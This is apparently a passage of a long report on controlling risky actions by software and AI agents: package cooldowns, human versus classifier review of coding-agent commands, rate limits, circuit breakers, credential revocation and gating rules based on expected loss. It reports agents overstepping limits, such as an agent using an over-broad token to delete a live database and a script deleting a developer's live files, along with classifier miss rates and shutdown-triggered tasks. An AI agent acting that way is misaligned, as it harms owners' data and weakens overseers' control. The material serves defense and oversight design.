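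A five-minute scan has little time to run a package and observe it, so OpenSourceMalware expects it to catch mainly copies of known malware and to miss, for example, code that waits before acting. OpenSourceMalware's other example, a harmless first version followed weeks later by a malicious one, is less convincing because if npm scans every version, it will scan the malicious one too.

### Cooldowns

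GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* describes a delay on the user's side. The new version is already public, but Dependabot doesn't propose it to a project until it has been available for three days. Most hijacked releases of popular packages disappear within hours, so three days leaves a wide margin. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), even a 12-hour delay would have blocked the axios and s1ngularity attacks on npm.

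Few projects had a cooldown before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 (9%) turned on the optional cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026, but none had abandoned it by the end of that period. Of those that set a general delay, 64% chose seven days. Many adopted the cooldown only after an automated code checker warned them that it was missing. Projects seem willing to keep a cooldown but unlikely to look for one, which is a good argument for making it the default.

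Dependabot's cooldown doesn't stop a developer from installing the newest version by hand. Paterson gives the example of someone installing LiteLLM with a single command outside the project where the cooldown is set. Installation tools can enforce the wait themselves, and npm has had an optional setting for this since February 2026. Cargo, which installs Rust packages, gained one in November, according to InfoQ's *Rust 1.100 Ships the Never Type after Ten Years* (2026).

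Companies can also enforce a cooldown for all their machines. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) describes a service that checks each npm download against rules the company sets. By default it blocks versions less than a day old, and administrators can approve exceptions. It is meant partly for coding agents, which often install packages without asking. The cooldown applies to any agent that sends its requests through the service, and nobody has to answer a prompt for every package.

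### PyPI's limit on old releases

PyPI's change closes a gap in protections that depend on a version's age. A PyPI release can contain several files, such as ones for different operating systems, and maintainers used to be able to add more at any time. An attacker with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. A cooldown that counted from the version's original release date would have let that file through.

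PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that the registry knew of no such attack but saw no technical obstacle to one. The 14-day limit mainly affected maintainers who added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. PyPI found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done this for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

The forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* gives a count of 1,295 projects that, over about a year, added a file of any kind to a release more than 14 days old. Projects blocked by the 14-day limit can publish a new version instead. One maintainer complained that the limit broke a nightly test of the publishing process, because it also applies to PyPI's test site.

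The limit would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, which used new releases. PyPI plans to add "staged previews" once Python's developers agree on a standard for them.

### If everyone waits

Paterson complains that people who wait before installing a new release rely on others to install malware first, which raises the question of who would find the malware if everyone waited. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports two answers from William Woodruff, who had popularized cooldowns: some people will always install new releases immediately, and security companies have a financial reason to find malware whether or not it has harmed anyone.

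In a discussion of Paterson's post, Woodruff cited the attack on LiteLLM as one that scanning companies had detected without needing victims, but a victim reported it first. The attack on Axios, which a scanner flagged first, is a better example.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before distributing it. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and a notice might alert maintainers to one they hadn't made. A queue would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" distribution. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better, but thought developers would be reluctant to give up instant distribution.

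A queue could slow honest developers a lot when packages depend on each other. Suppose a feature requires changes to four packages, and each developer has to wait for the previous package to become public. With a three-day queue, the last package would come out after 12 days. One of Brockmeier's readers suggested letting people install a queued version if they specify its version number, which would avoid most of this delay.

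### Security fixes and patient attackers

Publishing a security fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so waiting to install it is risky. Dependabot avoids some of this risk by proposing security updates immediately. But if a maintainer fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory, Dependabot treats the release as an ordinary update and waits three days before proposing it.

Any exemption also gives attackers a reason to disguise malware as a security fix. Brockmeier's readers discussed requiring a public vulnerability report before a release could skip the queue. The report would draw unwanted attention to a malicious release, but one reader pointed out that anyone can file one.

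Three days is a small part of the time many projects take to adopt a release. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects using Maven, a Java build tool, took to adopt releases after security events. The median was 10.4 days for projects with Dependabot's ordinary updates configured and 73.2 days for those with evidence of its security updates, though the difference may come from the kinds of projects that use each feature. An owner who usually takes ten weeks won't lose much by waiting three days, but one who normally patches an exposed website within hours could lose a lot.

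A cooldown does little against malware that stays hidden for longer than the cooldown lasts. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages published since August 2023. A three-day wait would probably have prevented few of their 40,000 downloads. GitHub also lists dormant backdoors and sabotage by maintainers as weaknesses of cooldowns.

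### Signing

Some developers would rather have authors sign their packages than make users wait. In the discussion InfoQ reported, one commenter complained that npm had refused for a decade to support author signatures, which Linux distributions have used since the 1990s. Another replied that Linux distributions are safer because fewer people can publish updates and updates take longer to arrive. A compromised build system would also sign malicious packages.

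The compromised package with valid provenance partly supports this reply. Its provenance came from a build workflow, whereas an author who kept a signing key on a separate device would be harder to impersonate. Staged publishing offers similar protection by requiring a maintainer's approval away from the build system. Neither would have stopped the xz Utils attacker, who had become a legitimate maintainer. A signature shows who approved a release, so users still need time or a scanner to find out whether it is harmful.

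### How carefully people review agents' requests

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a rate of 97%.

A high approval rate can reflect careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To test attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a test environment. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions, on the same commands.

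| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one (calculated) | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's statement that the testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. In this test, then, having a person check every command the classifier allowed would have added almost nothing.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This suggests that attention falls as requests add up, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes the time people spent on each request, which would help show whether they read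 the commands at all.

Anthropic benefits if customers trust auto mode, and the experiment was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

If the 13.6% catch rate is even roughly right, it weakens the case for gates that rely on frequent approvals. Waghmare and Sufi's strictest gate would have requested approval for all 29 attack actions they could identify. At that rate, users would have stopped about four of them.

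Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode without approvals or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals turned off.

Users pay more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans are easier to judge than isolated commands, and users see fewer of them than commands. Some of these rejections probably concern the software's design rather than its safety, so the 39% isn't comparable with the catch rate in the experiment.

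### Automated review of routine requests

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Its fast first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions instead.

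In the first version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, or about four in every thousand. Its miss rate varied more:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions (first version) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (first version) | 5.7% |
| Commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
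| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |

The first test used real mistakes, so it is the most informative about ordinary work, but it was also the smallest. The classifier missed nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

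Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

A developer named Kai, interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. Kai switches back to manual approval for work that affects other teams, such as reviewing their code. Anthropic chose this customer story, but Kai's practice matches the company's advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

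### When a timer is enough

A timed hold helps if someone is likely to learn something during the wait and can still stop the action. New releases of popular packages usually meet this condition, because scanners examine them and strangers can recognize malware without knowing the maintainer's plans.

When an agent writes an email to a customer, only a few people know whether the customer was supposed to receive it. If the email is held for ten minutes and none of them looks at it, it goes out unchanged. The delay becomes useful if the agent's user gets a list of pending messages and has time to read it.

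Timers and approvals also differ in what happens when nobody responds. A frozen npm account becomes active again after 72 hours, while a staged release stays in the queue. Letting an action proceed by default is reasonable if the likely damage is small or others have had a good chance to spot a problem. If an action could cause serious, permanent harm, it should wait for an answer, even if the approver is unavailable.

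A person must also decide whether to allow an action that is acceptable only if somebody wanted it. The command to delete a test database may look the same as the command to delete a live one, and a delay won't reveal which one the owner meant to delete. Automated reviewers are also weak at judging what the owner wanted, as the classifier's mistakes about consent show.

The person approving an action needs enough information to decide. If Railway had asked PocketOS's founder to approve the deletion of a volume and shown only the command, the deletion could have looked like routine work on the staging system. Railway would also have needed to tell the founder that the volume contained the live database and its backups.

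## Limiting the damage done before anyone responds

A slow response does less damage if the agent can't do much in the meantime. For an action that an agent repeats at a steady rate, a rough estimate is:

damage before containment ≈ rate of action × (detection latency + time from detection to containment)

The script that deleted a Windows developer's project removed about 48,000 live files in 103 seconds, or 466 a second. If somebody needed five minutes to notice and stop such a script, it could delete:

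466 × 300 seconds ≈ 140,000 files

The developer's project didn't contain that many files, so the script ran out first. With a cap of ten deletions a minute, it would have deleted 50 files in the same five minutes.

An agent can damage only what it can reach. Controls can limit the damage by reducing that reach, lowering the rate of damage, or shortening the time before someone responds. Backups make more of the damage reversible but do none of these things.

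| Control | What it changes | Cost in speed | Harm it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate or batch limit | Damage per minute or per request | Large legitimate jobs take longer | A single very harmful action |
| Automatic stop | Detection and containment time | False alarms interrupt work | Harm that the monitored measure doesn't reflect |
| Staged release | How many users a faulty change reaches | Each stage adds a wait | Faults that are rare or appear late |
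| Narrow credentials | What the agent can reach | Work halts when a permission is missing | Mistakes within the permissions |
| Backups under separate authority | How much of the damage is permanent | Little during the work, but restoring may need another person | Disclosures and settled payments |

### Rate and batch limits

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for giving agents access to tools, requires a rate limit for each combination of credential and network address. It recommends lower limits for resource-intensive operations. The service checks the limit before it runs any of the tool's code, so a refused request has no side effects. The limit also slows down anyone who steals the agent's credential.

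A limit has to count the files, records or recipients that a request affects, as a batch limit does, rather than the agent's commands. The Windows agent wrote a script and ran it, so a limit on commands would have counted one command and missed 55,550 deletions. PocketOS's agent deleted a whole database with one request. The file system or the online service has to count what a request affects, because the agent's own software may not detect what a script does.

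A cap low enough to protect the live files would also have delayed the job the developer wanted. At ten deletions a minute, removing the 7,332 files in the test copy would have taken more than 12 hours. The developer could have exempted the test copy's folder, but the script reached the live project through links in that folder, so the exemption would have been safe only if the file system checked where each link led. The cap also does less good when nobody is watching, because ten deletions a minute add up to 36,000 over a 60-hour weekend.

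For payments, the size of each action matters as much as the number of actions. *RATION* (2026), a method for setting agents' permissions, derives three kinds of limit from a user's request: the values the agent may use, the maximum for one action and the total across all actions. A support agent allowed to refund up to $200 at a time, ten times a minute, could wrongly refund $10,000 in five minutes. A total limit of $1,000 would stop it after five $200 refunds, but would also block correct refunds on a busy day.

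Disclosures are harder to limit with caps. An agent can email a customer database to a stranger in one message, so a cap of ten messages a minute wouldn't prevent the harm. A limit on attachment size might block the database, but it wouldn't stop a password, which fits in any message. One large payment can also do all its damage at once if the recipient withdraws the money. These actions need a check, such as an approval, before they take effect.

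Few developers seem to rely on hard limits. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 people who build agent products, eight restricted which tools their agents could access or how the agents could use them, and three set time or budget limits on actions. Fourteen checked whether the agent had completed its task correctly, often with another AI model. These checks can catch errors, but a check that runs after an action doesn't limit the damage already done.

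### Automatic stops

A circuit breaker automatically halts an agent when some measure passes a threshold. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes one for agents that manage cloud systems. Each agent has limits on tool calls, changes per period and spending. The breaker halts the agent's work and hands the problem to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same component, keeps requesting forbidden actions or makes a change that doesn't help fix the problem.

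A limit can take effect in stages. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the limit, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. In one of its case studies, a runaway agent used about $15 of AI processing before anyone noticed. The published estimate for ten or more agents failing in parallel is over $100 an hour.

Even an automatic breaker takes time to stop an agent. Suppose it trips after 100 deletions but needs two seconds to end the process. At 466 deletions a second, the script would delete about 1,030 files in total, over 90% of them after the breaker tripped. With a rate limit of ten deletions a minute, the agent would probably delete no more files during those two seconds.

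*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that circuit breakers leave tasks unfinished and that quotas reduce the quality of agents' work and need careful tuning. A threshold of 5,000 deletions would have interrupted the Windows agent even if it had deleted only the test copy. A threshold of 10,000 would have let it delete the test copy and still saved about 45,000 files. But it is easy to choose the right number after an incident, and no deletion threshold would have stopped an agent that was entering wrong prices.

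### Staged release

In a staged release, a change first goes to a small share of users or machines. It spreads further only if measures such as the crash rate stay normal. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, released new software in stages but did not do the same for changes to settings. InfoQ (2026) reports that this contributed to its outages in late 2025, when faulty settings spread to hundreds of data centers almost instantly. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which by default releases settings gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

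An operator can release a new version of an agent, or a new permission, in the same way. The agent can also do its own large jobs in stages, for example by changing ten records, checking them and then changing a hundred. Three stages with an hour's observation after each would add three hours. This delay is awkward when the change is itself a defense, because attackers don't pause during a gradual release. The settings that caused Cloudflare's outages, for example, were intended to improve security or detect bots.

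Small first stages also miss rare faults. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and releases a change to 1,000 of them. If the fault affects one customer in 10,000, the chance that the first stage includes at least one affected customer is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

### Narrow credentials and separate backups

A narrow credential allows only certain operations on certain resources, such as reading one database. PocketOS's agent found a token that was much broader. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, PocketOS needed the token only to manage web domains, but every Railway token of that kind carried full permissions. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is reconsidering how finely customers can restrict a token's permissions.

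*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes permissions that vary by system. An agent can read anything without approval, but needs approval to delete something from a development system and can't delete anything from a live one. These limits delay legitimate tasks that need a permission the agent doesn't have. They also fail if the agent can find a credential with broader permissions, as PocketOS's agent did, and they don't prevent mistakes in permitted actions, such as emailing the wrong customer.

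Tight limits can also save time by making approvals unnecessary. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run fully automatically because a sandbox (an isolated environment) limits the damage it can do. It is difficult to find the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent finish its task.

After the PocketOS deletion, IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) advised companies to isolate backups from agents. One way is to let the agent's account add backups, but reserve the power to delete them or shorten their retention for an account the agent can't use. This hardly slows the agent. The agent shouldn't be able to read the backups either, since it could disclose any copy it can read.

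### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because it could not quickly stop a program that was visibly malfunctioning. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had been traded and didn't test Power Peg again.

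In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had previously turned on Power Peg, so orders with that setting would work on seven servers and start Power Peg on the eighth. Installing the code in stages didn't reveal the mistake because the trading program that used the setting wasn't due to begin until August 1.

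Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept placing trades for customer orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own.

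Knight's senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions had grown steadily to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen showed neither the limit nor an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of the firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, so Knight knew how to build them.

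Staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The earlier code on those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began making the same error as the eighth. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss followed this change, but if orders were spread evenly across the servers, the change would have sent eight times as many orders to the faulty code.

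The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though it also depended on how prices moved before Knight got rid of the stock. Disconnecting the router after five minutes would probably have prevented most of the loss, even if nobody yet knew the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used weekend test data at Monday's market open and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

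### What it takes to stop an agent

Knight's staff could have disconnected one router, but an AI agent may have started work in several places, and ending its process doesn't necessarily end that work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process ends, but another program can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

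A full stop therefore has several parts:

1. End the agent's process.
2. Revoke its credentials and prevent it from getting new ones.
3. Cancel its queued and scheduled work.
4. Find the agents and programs it has started, and stop those too.

The order of steps in a shutdown can matter. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about a task that starts when an agent's regular signal disappears. The operator has to disable that task before ending the agent's process, or the shutdown will trigger it. If the agent runs a service that people need, a trusted replacement also has to take over before the shutdown.

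A command to cancel work is often only a request. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, which covers long-running jobs, a server must acknowledge a cancellation but is "not obligated to actually stop the work." The program that sent the request may then delete its record of the task without checking the result. The rule is reasonable because some work can't be interrupted safely, but it means an acknowledgment doesn't prove that the work stopped. *Airlock* (2026) found similar limits in the software that developers use to build agents. Most stop controls depend on the running program's cooperation, and only killing the process forces a stop. None of the controls it reviewed could identify which other agents had already used a bad result.

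Finding those other agents requires records made before the emergency. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every process that an agent starts or delegates. The agent must not be able to edit these records. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that an agent must not be able to alter the stop controls either, and adds that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it. An attacker could use that to shut down a service, so the controls must also check that the sender is authorized.

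*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking credentials so that revoking an agent's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but it works only once notice of the revocation reaches the services that accept the credentials. Zhu and Wang object that blindly revoking every credential derived from one agent's could stop a shared agent that also has valid work to do for someone else.

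The proposed alternative adds a fence at each outside service, a rule that refuses new actions based on the revoked authority. In simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that revoked the authority centrally without a fence. Both runs that added a fence blocked it. The tests were small and involved no real provider. The method also reports "indeterminate" when a service can't confirm its state, which is safer than assuming the stop worked. Even a confirmed stop doesn't reverse what the agent has already done.

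An operator can test a stop procedure with a harmless agent that has one scheduled job, one sub-agent and one temporary credential. After the stop, the operator should look for new activity in the services that receive the agent's requests, because the agent's own screen may show only that its process has ended.

### Revoking credentials in practice

Temporary credentials expire by themselves, but this can take hours. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives the example of a 12-hour session on Amazon's cloud service. Administrators can block all sessions that began before a chosen moment. The standard button also blocks sessions that begin within about the next 30 seconds, because the new rule takes time to spread. The block affects everyone who uses the same role (a shared set of permissions), and they may lose unsaved work. It doesn't affect sessions that begin later,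 so an agent that can still log in could start another. Giving each agent its own role lets the operator cut one off without interrupting the rest.

GitHub's revocation tools became more precise during 2026. In February, GitHub (2026) introduced tools for revoking credentials across a whole enterprise and for temporarily blocking logins during an investigation. Since March, anyone who finds an exposed token of any of the main types has been able to submit it for automatic revocation, even if it belongs to someone else. In June, GitHub added a way to revoke all of one user's credentials, and users can also revoke all of their own. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced an August addition that revokes credentials by type, for example all personal access tokens without revoking SSH keys.

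These tools can still miss an agent that runs as an app or inside a build job. According to GitHub's documentation, the bulk actions don't affect the installation tokens that apps use, the tokens of GitHub's build system, or most deploy keys, which give a machine access to a repository. To cut off an app, the owner has to suspend or uninstall it.

Deletion also takes time, because GitHub works through an enterprise's members in batches. It may delete credentials created after the process began, so staff should wait until it finishes before creating replacements. GitHub warns that bulk revocation will probably break automated systems and that restoring everything could take months. An owner who expects months of repairs will hesitate to revoke every credential on a suspicion, but may be willing to revoke one user's.

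## Setting response windows and choosing what to gate

An operator can decide whether an action needs a gate by comparing how long the action stays reversible with how long people take to start reversing it. If people nearly always start in time, the gate adds overhead but little protection. If they are often late, the decision depends on how much harm a failed reversal would cause.

### A rule based on expected loss

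Let U be the action's undo window. The response time runs from the act until somebody begins to undo it, so it includes noticing the mistake, deciding what to do and finding a person with the right access. Let q be the chance that the response comes after U. A gate is worth having if:

p × q × g × L > c

- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- g is the share of harmful actions that the gate catches.
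- L is the extra loss if the undo fails.
- c is the cost of the gate each time the agent takes the action. It covers the reviewer's time, the delay and any harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Without a gate, each action has an expected loss of p × q × L from failed reversals. A gate removes a share g of that loss and costs c whether or not the action is harmful.

If the reversal itself takes time, the operator should use the shorter response window in place of U.

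Response time can be far longer than detection time, as it was for PocketOS. An operator who applied the rule using PocketOS's ten-minute detection time would have concluded that almost any undo window was long enough.

L leaves out harm that occurs even when the undo works, such as a day without bookings. If D is the average size of that harm, the condition becomes:

p × g × (D + q × L) > c

A large D can justify gating an action even if people always reverse it in time. The examples below set D to zero to show the effect of the undo window alone.

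### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent deletes old databases to save storage. One deletion in 10,000 is a harmful mistake (p = 0.0001), and a failed undo costs an extra $50,000. A reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes and costs $1 per deletion, for a minute of work at $60 an hour.

The gate can save at most p × g × L = $4 per deletion on average, so it is worth $1 only if q is above 25%.

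Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 hours. The chance that a response takes longer than U hours is then:

q = e^(−U/12)

Setting q to 0.25 gives the break-even undo window:

U = 12 × ln(4) ≈ 16.6 hours

| Undo window | Chance that the response is too late | Average saving from the gate | Gate at $1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $4.00 | Yes |
| 1 hour | 92% | $3.68 | Yes |
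| 12 hours | 37% | $1.47 | Yes |
| 16.6 hours | 25% | $1.00 | Break-even |
| 24 hours | 14% | $0.54 | No |
| 48 hours | 2% | $0.07 | No |

The answer is sensitive to the inputs. The next table changes one at a time:

| Change | Break-even undo window |
|---|---|
| Harmful deletions are ten times as common | 44 hours |
| Harmful deletions are ten times rarer | None, since the gate saves at most $0.40 |
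| The mean response time is 24 hours | 33 hours |
| An automated check costs one cent and catches as much | 72 hours |
| The reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes | None, since the gate saves at most $0.68 |

The last row uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer who approves almost everything isn't worth a dollar here, even for a permanent deletion. The sensible response is to find a better or cheaper check, because the expected loss from an ungated permanent deletion is still $5.

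The same rule can set a target for response times. To do without the gate in the original example, the operator must begin at least 75% of reversals before the window closes. With exponential response times, the mean can then be no more than U ÷ ln(4):

| Undo window | Longest acceptable mean response time |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 hour | 43 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 22 seconds |

A team can meet the first target during ordinary working hours. The second requires somebody on call, and only software can meet the third reliably. If a failed undo cost $1 million instead of $50,000, the acceptable mean for the 48-hour window would fall to 11 hours.

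*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler rule. The agent checks with a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, when the action would exceed a spending limit, or when the action is on a list of irreversible ones. This rule is much easier to apply because it doesn't require estimating p or L. But the list only sorts actions into reversible and irreversible, so it might leave off a deletion with a one-hour undo window, even though in the example people would be too late to reverse it 92% of the time.

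### Why an average response time misleads

The exponential distribution makes the arithmetic easy, but it assumes that very slow responses are rare. PyPI's malware response in 2025 shows how wrong this can be. Its team handled 66% of reports within four hours, so 34% took longer. Since 24 hours is six periods of four hours, an exponential curve fitted to that figure predicts that the share still open after a day will be:

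0.34⁶ ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

At PyPI, 8% of reports took more than a day, about 50 times the share the curve predicts. Among 2,000 reports, that is about 160 instead of three.

PyPI's times start at the report, so they leave out detection and can't be used directly as response times for an agent's mistakes. They still show why a single average doesn't describe response times well, because most cases reach somebody who is available and knows what to do, while a few arrive at a bad time or are hard to resolve.

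The error can reverse a decision about whether to gate an action. In the million-dollar version of the example, p × g × L is $80. Suppose the undo window is 24 hours. If 0.15% of responses are late, the gate saves 12 cents per deletion and isn't worth a dollar. If 8% are late, it saves $6.40 and is worth the dollar.

An operator can estimate q by counting past responses instead of fitting a curve. If four of 50 responses began after the window had closed, q is about 8%. New operators can get this data from drills in which a colleague makes a harmless but unwanted change and records when somebody starts to reverse it. The people on duty shouldn't know about the drill in advance.

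A small number of drills can't show that late responses are rare. If none of 30 drills is late, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. (Statisticians use 3 ÷ n as the upper limit after n trials without a failure.) The record also omits mistakes nobody has noticed, which all count as late once U has passed.

### Nights and weekends

Agents act at all hours, but many of the people who could reverse their mistakes are only available during working hours. Suppose a team works from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and responds at once during those hours. If an agent makes a mistake after 17:00 on Friday, the team won't respond until 09:00 on Monday, up to 64 hours later.

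| Undo window | When an action's window closes before anyone is back | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Friday 17:00 to Sunday 09:00 | 24% |
| 48 hours | Friday 17:00 to Saturday 09:00 | 10% |
| 72 hours | Never | 0% |

Extending the window from 48 to 72 hours therefore covers every ordinary weekend, but a three-day weekend requires 88 hours. These thresholds are much more useful than the mean wait, which is 15 hours in this example.

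The operator can also use different values of q for different times of the week. With a 48-hour window, a deletion on Tuesday morning has a q of zero, while the same deletion on Friday evening has a q of 100%. A gate that applies only on Friday evening and night would catch the risky deletions without interrupting anyone on Tuesday.

There may be nobody to answer a gate at those hours. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a system for controlling companies' AI agents. When a request times out, the system terminates or holds it, depending on the company's settings. Holding the deletion of an old database until Monday uses a little extra storage. Holding payment of an invoice due on Sunday may incur a late fee, and holding a command that would lock out an attacker could be disastrous.

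*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes criteria for deciding how far to automate an action, divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If an attack must be stopped within five minutes and reviewing the command takes 20, the ratio is 0.25. When the ratio is below one, nobody can approve each action in time, so the operator must either automate the action without individual approval or not automate it.

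### Lengthening the undo window first

A longer undo window often prevents more loss than a gate does. In the worked example, a deletion with a one-hour window has an expected loss of $4.60. The gate saves $3.68 and costs $1, for a net gain of $2.68. Extending the window to 48 hours saves $4.51. The extension is the better choice unless it costs more than $1.83 per deletion, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

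*Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, builds such an extension into the system. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a setting or writes to a database, the system saves the earlier state. Its principle is that no action within the system's control is irreversible. This protection doesn't cover actions that affect the outside world, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for the irreversible ones.

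Commercial products work in a similar way. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025, which takes snapshots of files, databases, settings and code. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, warned that bank transfers and actions outside the company's control are harder to undo.

IT Brew also describes two inexpensive alternatives. CJ Combs, a consultant, worked with a cleaning company whose agent sometimes risked overwriting good records with new ones. Combs added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary buffer, where an employee can undo a mistake. Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends leaving critical jobs, such as deleting dormant accounts, to an ordinary script that also writes an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact steps for restoring it.

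Soft deletion has an advantage over a delay of the same length. If the system hides a database immediately and keeps it for 48 hours, customers and staff will notice that it is missing while it can still be restored. If the deletion waits in a queue for 48 hours, everything works normally until the database is gone for good, so people have no obvious reason to look. Sending an email has no equivalent of soft deletion, so messages can only be delayed, and somebody has to check the queue.

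Saved copies won't eliminate many approval requests if agents mostly do things other than edit files. Waghmare and Sufi simulated private backups in their replay of recorded agent runs. Agents added text to files 59 times, and 15 of those changes met the conditions for being treated as restorable. Treating them that way removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in the harmless runs. It removed 14 in the runs with an attacker's hidden instructions, where fewer requests aren't necessarily an improvement. Under their scheme, a copy of a private file can't justify a lower class for payments, changes to access, disclosures or any automation that the new file sets off.

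### Ten common actions

Undo windows differ between services, and often between ways of using the same service, as Railway's old deletion rules showed. Operators therefore need to check the window that applies to the way their agent uses the service.

The published window can also be much longer than the useful one. For example, npm's 72-hour withdrawal period doesn't help a user whose passwords were stolen seconds after installation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) advises describing undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a release.

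Gmail's Undo Send can delay an email by at most 30 seconds. A merchant can usually void a card charge until it settles, often at the end of the day. To reverse it after that, the merchant must issue a refund. Payments over FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, settle within seconds and are then final. The sender can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or have already spent it.

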